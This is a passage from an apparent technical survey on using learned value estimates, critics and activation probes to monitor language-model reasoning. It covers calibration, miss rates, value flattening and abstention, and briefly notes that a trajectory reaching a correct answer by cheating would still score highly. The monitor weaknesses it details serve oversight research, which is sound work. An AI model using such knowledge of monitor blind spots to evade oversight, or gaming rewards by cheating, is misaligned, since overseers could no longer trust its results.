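# Learned value estimates as an oversight signal for language model reasoning

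## What a value estimate measures and why it might help oversight

A value estimate is a number that predicts, partway through a language model's work on a problem, how likely that work is to end well. Current language models write intermediate reasoning before they answer, often thousands of tokens (the fragments of text they read and produce). A value estimate provides a running score for that reasoning. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. Researchers brought it to language models mostly to get more correct answers to mathematics problems, or the same number with less computation.

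Oversight means noticing that a system's reasoning has gone wrong, and stopping it or calling in a person, before anyone relies on the result. A value estimate, which is a running score of how likely the reasoning is to succeed, might help with this. How much it can help depends on exactly what it measures, which is narrower than it first appears.

### Value, with a worked example

The *policy* is the language model seen as a rule for choosing the next token or step: given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of tokens, steps or actions that a policy produces on one task, and a *prefix* is the part produced so far. The *value* of a prefix is the final reward to expect if the policy carries on from there. In mathematics a program can usually check the final answer, so the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the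 expected reward is just a probability. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_{1:t}$ for the first $t$ tokens of the response and $\pi$ for the policy,

$$V(x, y_{1:t}; \pi) = P_\pi(\text{correct} \mid x, y_{1:t}).$$

This is the definition that Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, use to decide when a model should give up on a problem. In their slides for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Davidov and colleagues work a small case. The prompt asks for half of 24, and the policy has written "To halve 24 : 24". The next token is a division sign with probability 0.82 or a multiplication sign with probability 0.18. After the division sign the value is 0.95, and after the multiplication sign it is 0.27. The value before the choice is the average of the two, weighted by how often the policy takes each branch:

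$$0.82 \times 0.95 + 0.18 \times 0.27 \approx 0.83.$$

In the trajectory on the slides, the policy samples the multiplication sign, writes 24 × 2 = 48, and reaches a wrong final answer. The value falls from 0.83 to 0.27 at one token, before the policy has written any wrong answer. It stays above zero because the policy still has some chance of recovering.

The possible changes also average out to zero, with a rise of 0.12 at probability 0.82 balancing a fall of 0.56 at probability 0.18. This holds at every prefix if the values are exact and no reward arrives along the way. Reinforcement learning researchers call the step-to-step change, plus any reward received in between, the temporal-difference (TD) error. A big fall in a true value is therefore always unexpected given what the policy usually does, which is why people hope to use such falls as alarms.

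The standard way to measure the true value of a prefix is to let the policy finish it many times and count the share of correct endings, which gives the *Monte Carlo value*. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) ran 50 continuations from every step of every response they studied in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. With 50 continuations, the standard error is still about 7 percentage points when the true value is one half, and running that many takes too much compute for live traffic. A *value estimate* is a learned prediction of the same quantity and takes much less compute.

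### The same text, a different policy

Value depends on both the prefix and the policy that continues it. Suppose a more careful policy reached the same "24 : 24" and chose the division sign 99% of the time. If the two later values stayed the same, the prefix would have a value of 0.94 instead of 0.83, even though its text was unchanged.

This matters because the policy that supplied the training data is often not the policy under watch. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a scorer's error accordingly. Write $r$ for the score, $q^{\pi_1}$ for the true chance of success under the policy that generated the training continuations, and $q^{\pi_2}$ for the chance under the policy now in use. Then

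$$r - q^{\pi_2} = (r - q^{\pi_1}) + (q^{\pi_1} - q^{\pi_2}).$$

Better training can shrink the first bracketed term but not the second. When a weak 2-billion-parameter model continued the text, the scores were too high on average, as expected if the training continuations came from something stronger.

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a scorer on continuations by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then used it to guide both that model and larger ones. On competition mathematics, its gain over a plain majority vote was 6.0 points for the 1.5-billion model and 1.4 points for a 14-billion one. One possible reason for the smaller gain is that the scorer was trained on a different model's continuations, but the sampling budgets also differed. An overseer who replaces a model but keeps the old monitor has the same mismatch between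 monitor and model.

### From verifiers to value-guided search

The scorers in use today grew out of a method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions to each school-level problem, then trained a second network, an *outcome verifier*, to predict which solutions were right, using only the final answer to label them. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions and returned the one with the highest score, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. An outcome verifier can be trained to score only finished solutions, but they also had theirs make a prediction after every token. They noted that this amounts to a value function, and found that it ended up a better verifier than one that scored only finished solutions.

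A final answer does not show where a failed solution went wrong, a weakness of outcome rewards that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists. Process supervision was developed to address this. People, or later other models, label each step, and a *process reward model* (PRM) learns to score steps. As *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) recounts, Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that PRMs were better than outcome models at picking the best of several solutions but about equally good as a training signal. Lightman and colleagues, using many more human labels and harder problems, then found a clear advantage for PRMs in picking solutions. Their paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), is one of the few in this line of work to make a safety argument, that process supervision makes interpretable reasoning more likely and that outcome supervision is "harder to scrutinize".

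Other researchers used scores to guide the model as it wrote. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) searched over reasoning steps with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from game-playing programs, and kept an estimate of the future reward each step would bring. *Alphazero-like Tree-Search can guide large language model decoding and training* (2023) used a learned value function to guide the tree search. Work on value-guided search continues with *Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search* (2026), which relies on a frozen value model and acknowledges that stale or miscalibrated values can put candidates in the wrong order.

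*Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that writers often use "reward model" and "value model" interchangeably. The confusion is worst for process reward models (PRMs), because the name covers models with two different targets. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a PRM in the strict sense, which judges whether the current step is correct, from a *value model*, a separate network trained to output value estimates, which predict whether the whole attempt will succeed. Many so-called PRMs learn from Monte Carlo continuations and are therefore value models.

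In the half-of-24 example, the multiplication sign is a wrong step, but its value is still 0.27. One common labelling rule, which Zhang and colleagues tried, counts a step as correct if any of eight continuations reaches the right answer. This rule would label a step with value 0.27 as correct about 92% of the time ($1 - 0.73^8$).

The difference also shows up in results. Zhang and colleagues compared a scorer trained on 860,000 Monte Carlo-labelled examples with one trained on 264,000 human-labelled ones. The Monte Carlo scorer was slightly better at choosing the best of eight answers (65.9% to 64.9%) but much worse at finding the first wrong step in a solution, with an F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions) of 40.1 against 56.5. An overseer needs the strict kind of PRM to find where the reasoning broke, and a value estimate to judge whether to trust the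 outcome. Some systems use both, such as the search method in *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing* (2024).

### A number without reasons

Value-guided search creates its own oversight problem. In the best setup Wang and colleagues found, the model writes text in blocks of 4,096 tokens, the value model scores each block, and the search discards the lower-scoring half and continues from the rest. A person who reads the surviving text sees reasoning that looks sound but doesn't see the discarded alternatives, and the only recorded reason for keeping one block over another is its higher score. If the value model has a quirk, it shapes the reasoning in a way the reader can't detect from the text.

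The essay *o1 is a bad idea* raises the related worry that training which rewards any pattern leading to better answers may favour text that helps the model reach those answers but no longer means what it appears to mean.

A value estimate is a number, so it is easy to log and can be audited in ways that a hunch about a paragraph can't. An overseer can store the score of every prefix, compare it later with how the attempt ended, and rerun the model from a suspicious prefix 50 times to see whether the score was about right.

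There is also some evidence that the obvious alternatives, such as asking the model how confident it is, are weak. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) measured the stated confidence of four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters at each step of mathematical solutions containing a known first error. At the step with that error, average stated confidence was between 95.3% and 99.9%. A monitor built on that signal would have had almost no indication of the error, though these models are small and larger ones may do better.

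Another alternative is to read the reasoning. Du and colleagues describe two similarly worded steps from one geometry solution in which the model stops to check for a mistake. The first did not change the chance of reaching the correct answer. The second found a sign error in a point's coordinates and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. Language models did poorly when asked to pick out such decisive steps from the text.

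This finding is also a problem for value estimates, because a learned scorer that sees only the text has much of the same difficulty as a reader. Du and colleagues also trained models to predict value from the text and derived each step's importance from the predictions. These importance estimates reached about half the achievable score on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10 to 20% of it on responses that ended in a correct one.

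### What people propose to do with it

The simplest proposal is to flag low scores as they occur. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, list monitoring a model's output during generation as one use of a well-calibrated process reward model. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, built such a monitor for models that reason in words before driving a car or moving a robot arm. Their value model takes the camera images and the reasoning so far as input, and flags the reasoning when its predicted chance of being correct falls below a threshold.

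Other researchers would respond to a low score with *abstention*, which means stopping or withholding the answer and handing the case to a fallback. Davidov and colleagues stop generation when the estimated value falls below the value assigned to the fallback, which may be a human expert or a stronger model. Park and colleagues mention "I don't know" as a possible response but did not implement it. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) suggest stopping or asking for human review when their score predicts that offensive text will follow. Their score is unusual because it estimates how bad the text will be at its worst point, rather than the chance that it will end correctly.

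Disagreement among value models is also a warning that their scores may be unreliable. Models trained slightly differently tend to agree on familiar material and disagree on unfamiliar material, so the spread of their scores hints at *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from too little relevant training data. *Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning* (2025) uses this spread to choose among candidates in a search. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) gives an example in which a PRM scored a wrong step of an unfamiliar kind at 0.85 and a correct, familiar one at 0.76. Under small random changes to the network, the variance of the score was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one.

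The last proposal is to treat a sudden change in value as an anomaly worth checking. The papers cited here mostly supply components of this proposal rather than the proposal itself. Du and colleagues search for lasting jumps in Monte Carlo value to find the steps that mattered. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) read a value-like signal from a model's internal activations and saw it drop just before the model abandoned an approach. They suggest that such a signal could help auditors who do not want to rely on a model's reports about itself. *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for robot value models, tests whether the steepest fall in value coincides with the start of an error.

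Most of this work had goals other than oversight. Davidov and colleagues wanted to save computing and raise accuracy on the questions a model does answer, Park and colleagues wanted to spend fewer samples on easy problems, and the two papers on uncertainty were about improving search. The main exceptions are the two projects with Karnik and the audit idea in *The Value Axis*. The difference in goals matters because a value estimate misses whatever its reward leaves out. If the reward depends only on a correct final answer, a trajectory that gets there by cheating has high value, and a perfect estimator will score it highly.

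### Ranking, calibration and counting errors

Search only has to pick the best candidate, so it only requires scores that give the right *ranking*. An overseer who stops a model when its score falls below 0.5 needs *calibration*, which means that about half of the cases scored 0.5 should succeed. Park and colleagues point out that scores can be transformed in ways that preserve their ranking but ruin their calibration. They also found that popular PRMs tend to score too high.

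Three measures recur throughout this literature.

- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.
- The **Brier score** is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better.
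- **Expected calibration error** (ECE) sorts predictions into bins, takes the gap between average prediction and actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size.

This example has three hypothetical scorers and four attempts, two that end wrong and two that end right. The ECE uses two bins, split at 0.5.

| Scorer | Scores for wrong, wrong, right, right | AUROC | Brier | ECE | Wrong attempts scored below 0.5 |
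|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0 of 2 |
| B | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| C | 0.10, 0.20, 0.80, 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 2 of 2 |

Scorer A is ideal for search but useless with a threshold of 0.5. Scorer B has the lowest ECE of the three but carries no information about any particular attempt, so a low ECE alone is little evidence that a scorer is informative.

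Once a monitor has a threshold, its *false alarms* (sound cases it flags) and *misses* (bad cases it lets through) are what matter. On the driving model, the monitor that Karnik, Lee and colleagues built flagged 10.3% of correct reasoning traces and missed 13.6% of incorrect ones. Another AI model labeled the traces correct or incorrect. When a different model labeled a smaller sample, the miss rate rose to 28.8%.

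How useful those rates are depends on how common errors are. In the driving test, 24.1% of traces were wrong, so the monitor would raise about 286 flags per 1,000 traces, and 208 of them (73%) would be justified. If the monitor had the same rates on a system that made errors in 1% of traces, it would raise about 111 flags per 1,000 and only 9 would be justified, so a reviewer would have to open about thirteen flagged cases to find one error.

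## Training a separate model to estimate value

The most direct way to get a value estimate is to train a second network to predict it. Researchers call this value model a *critic* when they train it alongside the policy in reinforcement learning. Most of the evidence concerns critics, because a standard training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), requires one. In its simplest form, PPO subtracts the critic's prediction at each token from the attempt's final reward. The difference, called the *advantage*, determines whether the policy becomes more or less likely to write that token again. An overseer would instead use the predictions to monitor the policy's reasoning, and a critic that is good enough for training may do that poorly.

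### From graded answers to a trained network

Training takes four steps.

1. **Sample.** The policy writes several responses to each problem, eight in most of the experiments below.
2. **Grade.** A program checks each final answer and records 1 or 0.
3. **Label the prefixes.** The simple way is to copy the grade to every prefix of the response. The expensive way is to pick some prefixes and label each with its Monte Carlo value, which takes fresh continuations.
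4. **Fit the network.** Engineers take a copy of a language model and swap the layer that scores possible next tokens for one that outputs a single number. Training then reduces the average squared gap between that number and the label.

A trained critic gives a value at every token in a single pass over a response, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes. During reinforcement learning the policy keeps changing, so developers have to refit the critic after every batch. Monitoring a finished model is easier because its policy no longer changes.

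Both kinds of label are right on average, since a copied grade is the result of one continuation, but copied grades are noisier. If the true value is $v$, a copied grade has variance $v(1-v)$ and an average over $K$ continuations has variance $v(1-v)/K$. At a true value of 0.5, a copied grade is always off by 0.5, while the average has a standard error of 0.17 with nine continuations and 0.03 with 256. Copying requires no extra continuations, but all 2,000 labels from a 2,000-token response then come from one outcome.

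Generating fresh continuations takes a lot of computation. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, calculated how much for a typical case, in which each 2,048-token response is cut into pieces of about 120 tokens and the policy writes four continuations of about 1,024 tokens from each cut. The policy then writes about 34 extra tokens for every token of the original response, and a training step takes 4.3 times as much computation as in ordinary PPO.

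A third kind of label blends the final grade with the critic's own later predictions, which reduces noise but means that the critic learns partly from itself. A setting called $\lambda$ controls the blend. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) showed why this works poorly for long reasoning. The weight of the grade shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ for each token further from the end. At the customary $\lambda$ of 0.95, the weight is 0.6% after 100 tokens, so the start of a long response gets almost no information about how the response ended. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic removes this decay and makes every token's label a copy of the final grade.

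Yuan and colleagues also found a problem with initializing the critic from a reward model trained to score only finished responses, as many developers had done. Such a model gave lower scores to earlier positions simply because the response was less complete there. Early tokens therefore got credit they hadn't earned, and the policy's responses collapsed in length. Their method, VC-PPO, addresses this by training the critic on a fixed policy's responses before reinforcement learning begins. With both repairs, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 41.9% on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, compared with 5.6% with ordinary PPO. An overseer who used an off-the-shelf reward model to score a half-finished response would run into the same bias and see low scores early on, even when the work was sound.

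VAPO, a later recipe by many of the same researchers, adds further adjustments for responses of very different lengths. It did not clearly improve on PPO when Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried it on two smaller models in *TPPO*. VAPO's average mathematics score was 32.0% on one model, where PPO scored 34.6%, and 37.6% on the other, where PPO scored 37.5%.

### How closely critics follow the true value

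Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) tested critics against Monte Carlo values in *VinePPO*. They took DeepSeekMath 7B's responses to competition problems, ran 256 continuations from each step, and counted the critic as right if its estimate was within 0.05 of the share that succeeded. The critic's accuracy was low at first and rose to only about 65% by the end of training. It often gave high values to prefixes that nearly always failed and low values to ones that nearly always succeeded.

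Even the 65% probably overstates the critic's accuracy. VinePPO, which replaces the critic with an average over nine fresh continuations, scored between 70% and 90% on the same test. But an average over nine continuations can't fall within 0.05 of one half, because the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9. Most of the correct estimates must therefore have been for prefixes with values near 0 or 1. The 65% is little evidence of how well the critic estimates the doubtful prefixes in between, which matter most to an overseer.

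Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did little better than chance. Its errors also grew as the response went on. They suspect that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the critic to rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied. This is a problem for oversight because the critic is least accurate near the end of the response, when someone has to decide whether to accept the answer.

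The usual check on a critic, *explained variance*, did not reveal the problem. It measures the share of the variation in outcomes that the critic's predictions account for. In these runs it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic, but a critic can score well largely by learning which problems are easy. Developers still use the measure. *T1* (September 2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, uses it to tune a full-size separate critic. In exploratory runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, explained variance rose from −39 to 0.11 when the critic's learning rate was raised from 10 to 20 times the policy's. A value below zero means the critic's predictions are worse than predicting the same number every time, so the measure does identify a broken critic, but it doesn't show whether a working one follows the reasoning within a response.

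### Value flattening

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, named this failure *value flattening*, meaning that a critic's estimates stay nearly constant within a response while the true value changes sharply. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on competition mathematics with PPO. For 64 responses, they measured Monte Carlo values at 19 points in each response, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. Those values often jumped or dropped between neighbouring points, while the critic's estimates barely moved and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. As training went on, the critic got better at separating responses that would end right from those that would end wrong, but its estimates varied less and less within each response.

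In the TPPO study, Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B-Base to measure how often a critic gets the direction of change in value right. They compared its estimates with Monte Carlo values at points a tenth of a response apart. The two moved in the same direction 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, no better than chance. In one response, the policy went from a correct step to the false claim that $x = 0$ was the only solution. The Monte Carlo value fell by 0.992, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. Part of the overall disagreement is noise in the Monte Carlo values, since many of the true changes are tiny, but noise can't explain an error as large as the one in that response. The two studies share six authors, so their evidence isn't fully independent.

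Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the copied grade. Suppose a response has $T$ tokens and outcome $R$, and the critic's predictions are $v_1, \dots, v_T$ with mean $\bar v$. Split each error into $(v_t - \bar v) + (\bar v - R)$ and square it:

$$(v_t - R)^2 = (v_t - \bar v)^2 + 2(v_t - \bar v)(\bar v - R) + (\bar v - R)^2.$$

Now average over all tokens. The middle term disappears, because deviations from a mean add up to zero, which leaves

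$$\text{mean squared error} = (\bar v - R)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(v_1, \dots, v_T).$$

The first term depends only on the average prediction, and the second is the variance of the predictions within the response. So for a given average prediction, a critic has the lowest loss on any single response if it predicts the same number throughout.

The loss does not favour flat estimates in general. The half-of-24 example from the previous section shows why, using only the prefixes just before and just after the policy picks an operation. Over many attempts, a critic that gives the true values (0.83 before, then 0.95 or 0.27) has an average loss of 0.1086, of which 0.0915 comes from the first term and 0.0171 from the variance. A flat critic that gives 0.83 at both prefixes has no variance term, but its first term is 0.1427, so its loss is higher because its estimates follow the outcomes less closely.

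Wang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed prefix, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average outcome over all the ways the policy might continue, which is the prefix's value. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training on copied grades would therefore recover the true values, including any sudden drops.

Flattening must therefore come from the limits of real training. A few hundred tokens into a response, almost every prefix is unique, so the critic sees only one of the ways it could have ended. A network that memorised its training responses could bring the loss close to zero by predicting 1 at every token of the correct responses and 0 at every token of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues point to a second cause. Neighbouring prefixes differ by only one token, so the critic represents them almost identically and each update pushes their estimates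 in the same direction. They also trained critics on FrozenLake, a simulated grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. With the training setup fixed, the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew, which is consistent with limited training as the cause.

Their remedy, SP³O, applies the loss at only three points in each response, at 30%, 60% and 90% of its length, with a fourth at 95% for long responses. Compared with ordinary PPO, the squared error in the shape of the value curve fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main points. SP³O trains the critic at those same points, so the figures don't show how well it does between them. The policy's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6%. Three randomly placed points gave 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. This is some evidence against the variance term as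 the main cause, because that term applies equally to three random points and three fixed ones.

TPPO keeps the loss at every token and changes how the critic builds up its estimate. By Bayes' rule, when the policy writes token $a_t$ after prefix $s_t$, the log-odds of success change by

$$\log \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}.$$

In the half-of-24 example, the policy writes the multiplication sign in about 6% of the attempts that succeed and 76% of those that fail. Writing it therefore divides the odds of success by about 13, lowering the value from 0.83 to 0.27. The TPPO critic outputs one such change per token and adds them up, but the changes it learns are not guaranteed to be correct.

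The policies that Wang and colleagues trained this way scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher in mathematics than those trained with PPO. The critic improved much less. In a controlled test with a fixed policy, it identified the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss function. Training can benefit from a weak signal because it averages over many tokens. A monitor has to judge a single response, so an alarm for falling value that is right 53% of the time is nearly useless for monitoring.

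Other recent fixes address noisy labels. Gonzalez (2026) found that problems with highly variable outcomes can dominate the critic's updates, so *EasyPPO* gives them less weight. With right-or-wrong rewards, these are the problems that the policy solves about half the time. EasyPPO's best AIME score was 2.28% higher than PPO's in relative terms, but a better policy is only indirect evidence of a better critic, as the TPPO results show. *Start Classifying* (2026) replaces the squared-error target with a classification task.

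A flat critic is still somewhat useful to an overseer. It can separate promising responses from hopeless ones, which may be enough to decide whether to abstain. But it can't show where the reasoning went wrong, and an alarm that depends on sudden falls in value would rarely go off.

### Critics that reason before they score

Shan and colleagues argue that the form of the critic is also part of the problem. An ordinary critic turns a prompt and a partial response into a number in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Theorists have proved that transformers, the networks behind language models, can compute only functions in TC⁰ when they work this way. TC⁰ is a class of shallow, mostly parallel computations. Theorists have also constructed decision problems whose values are as hard to compute as anything in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists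 believe that P is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no one-pass critic can represent all of these values, and a larger network of the same kind won't help. A critic that writes out intermediate steps doesn't have this limit.

The paper's experiments are more persuasive than its theoretical argument, which proves that some value functions are out of reach but does not show that the values of mathematics solutions are among them. The hardness result concerns value under the best possible policy, whereas a critic estimates value under the current one. The result also assumes that the written reasoning can grow with the problem, but the critics in the paper's training runs write at most 1,024 tokens.

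Shan and colleagues froze Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy and trained ordinary critics of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to predict its value, using ten random seeds for each size. They tested the critics on 14,190 prefixes from 1,024 problems, with 16 continuations from each prefix as the reference. The error was about the same at every size and varied widely between seeds. They then trained *generative critics*, which write reasoning about the partial solution and finish with a whole number from 0 to 10. These had lower error at every size, improved steadily with size, and varied much less between seeds.

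The errors are still large for a monitor. On problems like those in training, the mean squared error was 0.067 for an ordinary critic and 0.053 for a generative one, or typical errors of about 26 and 23 percentage points. Part of this error is noise in the reference values. Typical errors were larger on MATH-500, an easier set of problems, at 36 and 28 points. When choosing among eight possible continuations, the ordinary critic picked the best one 20% of the time and the generative critic 33%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

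A generative critic writes an explanation alongside its score, which an ordinary critic can't do. In one case, the policy wrongly dismissed a valid solution, and the generative critic identified the mistake and lowered its estimate from 0.6 to 0.1. A reviewer could check such an explanation against the text, but one example doesn't show that the explanations usually match the real reasons for the scores.

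Critics that generate text are also slower. The critic writes about 300 tokens for each 120-token piece of the response, or 2.5 tokens for every token it monitors, and a training step takes 2.1 times as much computation as PPO. Scoring the response at fewer points would reduce the computation. The policy scored only modestly higher, averaging 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks in a single run, compared with a mean of 50.9% over three runs with VC-PPO.

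The same team tested whether a strong general model could estimate value without special training. They gave GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, the problem and the partial solution and asked for the chance of success. Its mean squared error was 0.164. Adding the policy's size and average success rate to the prompt, along with an instruction to judge the policy's ability from the partial solution, cut the error to 0.129, a typical miss of 36 percentage points. The trained 8-billion-parameter critic had an error of 0.051 with the same hints.

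GPT-5 is far better at mathematics than the model it was judging, but it lacked information about how often that model makes mistakes and how often it recovers from them. Greater mathematical skill doesn't supply that information, even in today's stronger models. An overseer who asks a strong model how likely a weaker model's attempt is to succeed should expect poor estimates, unless the strong model has some record of how the weaker one performs.

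### Inferring ability from past results

*V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a value model to estimate the chance that a policy will solve a new problem. The model takes as input the new problem and a list of problems the policy has already tried, each marked 1 or 0 for success or failure. A frozen language model turns each problem into a list of numbers, and TabPFN, a network built for statistical prediction from small tables, uses these numbers and the past results to make the estimate. When the policy changes, the user updates the list of past results without retraining the network.

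Because some policies are much stronger than others, a value model can reduce its error by learning only whether the policy is strong and ignoring the new problem. Zhang and colleagues counter this with an extra loss on pairs of problems from the same policy's record, one solved and one failed, that trains the model to score the solved problem higher. Knowing the policy's overall strength doesn't help the model rank the two problems, since it is the same for both.

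V0 was tested on three policies while they were being trained with GRPO, a method that uses no critic. In the first pass through the data, V0 separated problems the policy would solve from those it would fail with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.89. An ordinary value model, which has to learn each policy from scratch, scored 0.64 to 0.73. Over the whole of training the gap narrowed, and for one policy it nearly closed (0.904 against 0.898).

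An overseer who replaces one model with another might need only a few hundred graded results from the new model to update a monitor like V0. But V0 predicts from the prompt alone, before any reasoning exists. The overseer can use that prediction to send a hard problem to a stronger model or a person. Catching a promising attempt that goes wrong halfway through would still require a monitor of the reasoning.

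### Models trained without a critic

Many current models were trained without a critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each problem and compares each response's reward with the group average. Every token in a response then gets the same credit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (June 2026), a survey, describes such critic-free methods as the default for language models. One reason is that a critic is typically as large as the policy and so doubles the memory needed.

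A model trained with GRPO has no critic for an overseer to read. The group average is no substitute, because it is one number for the whole problem and takes several complete attempts to compute. The overseer would have to train a separate value model. The graded responses from GRPO could serve as training data, but the early ones come from weaker versions of the policy. Fresh responses from the finished model would avoid that mismatch. Monte Carlo labels would also be more practical, because the finished policy no longer changes and the overseer could run the continuations once for a training set instead of at every update. The overseer could also fit a small probe to the policy's own activations, which would take less compute than training a second language model.

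## Reading value from a model's own activations

For every token a language model writes, each layer produces a list of numbers called a *hidden state* (more loosely, the model's activations), which later layers use to choose the next token. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. If hidden states differ between reasoning that will succeed and reasoning that will fail, a probe can use the difference to estimate value without a second language model.

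### Training a probe

Training starts, as it does for a critic, with graded responses from the policy. The developer then records the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, such as the last token of each step, and fits a classifier to predict the grade. The simplest classifier, a linear probe, multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a list of learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the result to a probability with the logistic function $\sigma$:

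$$P(\text{correct} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

The policy itself does not change.

Probes take very little computation. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a model with 2.6 billion parameters whose hidden states have 2,048 numbers each. A linear probe needs 2,048 multiplications to read one such state, while a separate value model as large as the studied model would need about 2.6 billion per token. Probes can also learn from little data. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained theirs on 100 mathematics problems, and for one model 20 problems worked as well. But the overseer needs access to the model's internals, and a model with different hidden states needs a new probe.

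A separate value model has to work out from the text how the policy is doing, while a probe starts from the hidden states the policy computed from that text. This gives the probe only a limited advantage, because the hidden states can make information easier to extract but can't contain anything that the text and the policy's weights don't determine.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which tokens it uses. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance at predicting a model's eventual answer partway through its reasoning, but attention probes, which learn to weight and combine many tokens, succeeded.

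### Judging intermediate answers

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait", and then check it or try another route. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut these models' responses into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another language model find the answer in each chunk and mark it right or wrong. They then trained a probe to predict whether the answer was right from the hidden state at the chunk's last token. They did this for six open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of logic puzzles.

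For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on competition problems from MATH and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. The probe was well calibrated when the training and test problems came from the same source. Across the 24 combinations of model and problem set, the ECE ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 and was 0.10 or less in 21 of them.

Calibration got much worse on harder problems. When Zhang and colleagues applied the 8-billion-parameter model's MATH probe to AIME, its AUROC was only slightly lower than that of a probe trained on AIME (0.76 against 0.80), but its ECE was 0.28 instead of 0.10. A likely reason is that about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, compared with 35% on AIME, so a probe trained on MATH would overestimate the chance that an AIME answer is right. An overseer who keeps the same threshold for harder problems would then miss more errors.

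These probes estimate whether the answer the model has just reached is right. This differs from the value of the prefix, because the model may still correct a wrong answer. In an experiment closer to value estimation, the team trained a probe to predict from each paragraph of a chunk whether the next answer would be right. Its accuracy rose from 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk to 79% at the end. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because always predicting "right" would score about 77%. The ECE reached its minimum of 0.03 about 60% of the way through, so the scores were well calibrated on average before the answer was complete.

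Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the 8-billion-parameter model early on MATH. Each time the model reached an answer, the probe scored it, and the system accepted the first answer that scored above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens and got 88.2% of the problems right, compared with 88.6% without early exit. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was less accurate, getting about 82.5% right compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same length.

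The saving from early exit is good evidence that high scores are reliable on familiar problems. It doesn't test the low scores, which an overseer would use to find errors. If a wrong answer scores too low to trigger an exit, the model continues as it would have without early exit.

### Comparing probes with readers of the text

A probe may succeed by picking up things that are obvious from the text, such as a long, hesitant response or a hard question. To test for this, researchers have trained classifiers on the text alone and compared their results with the probe's.

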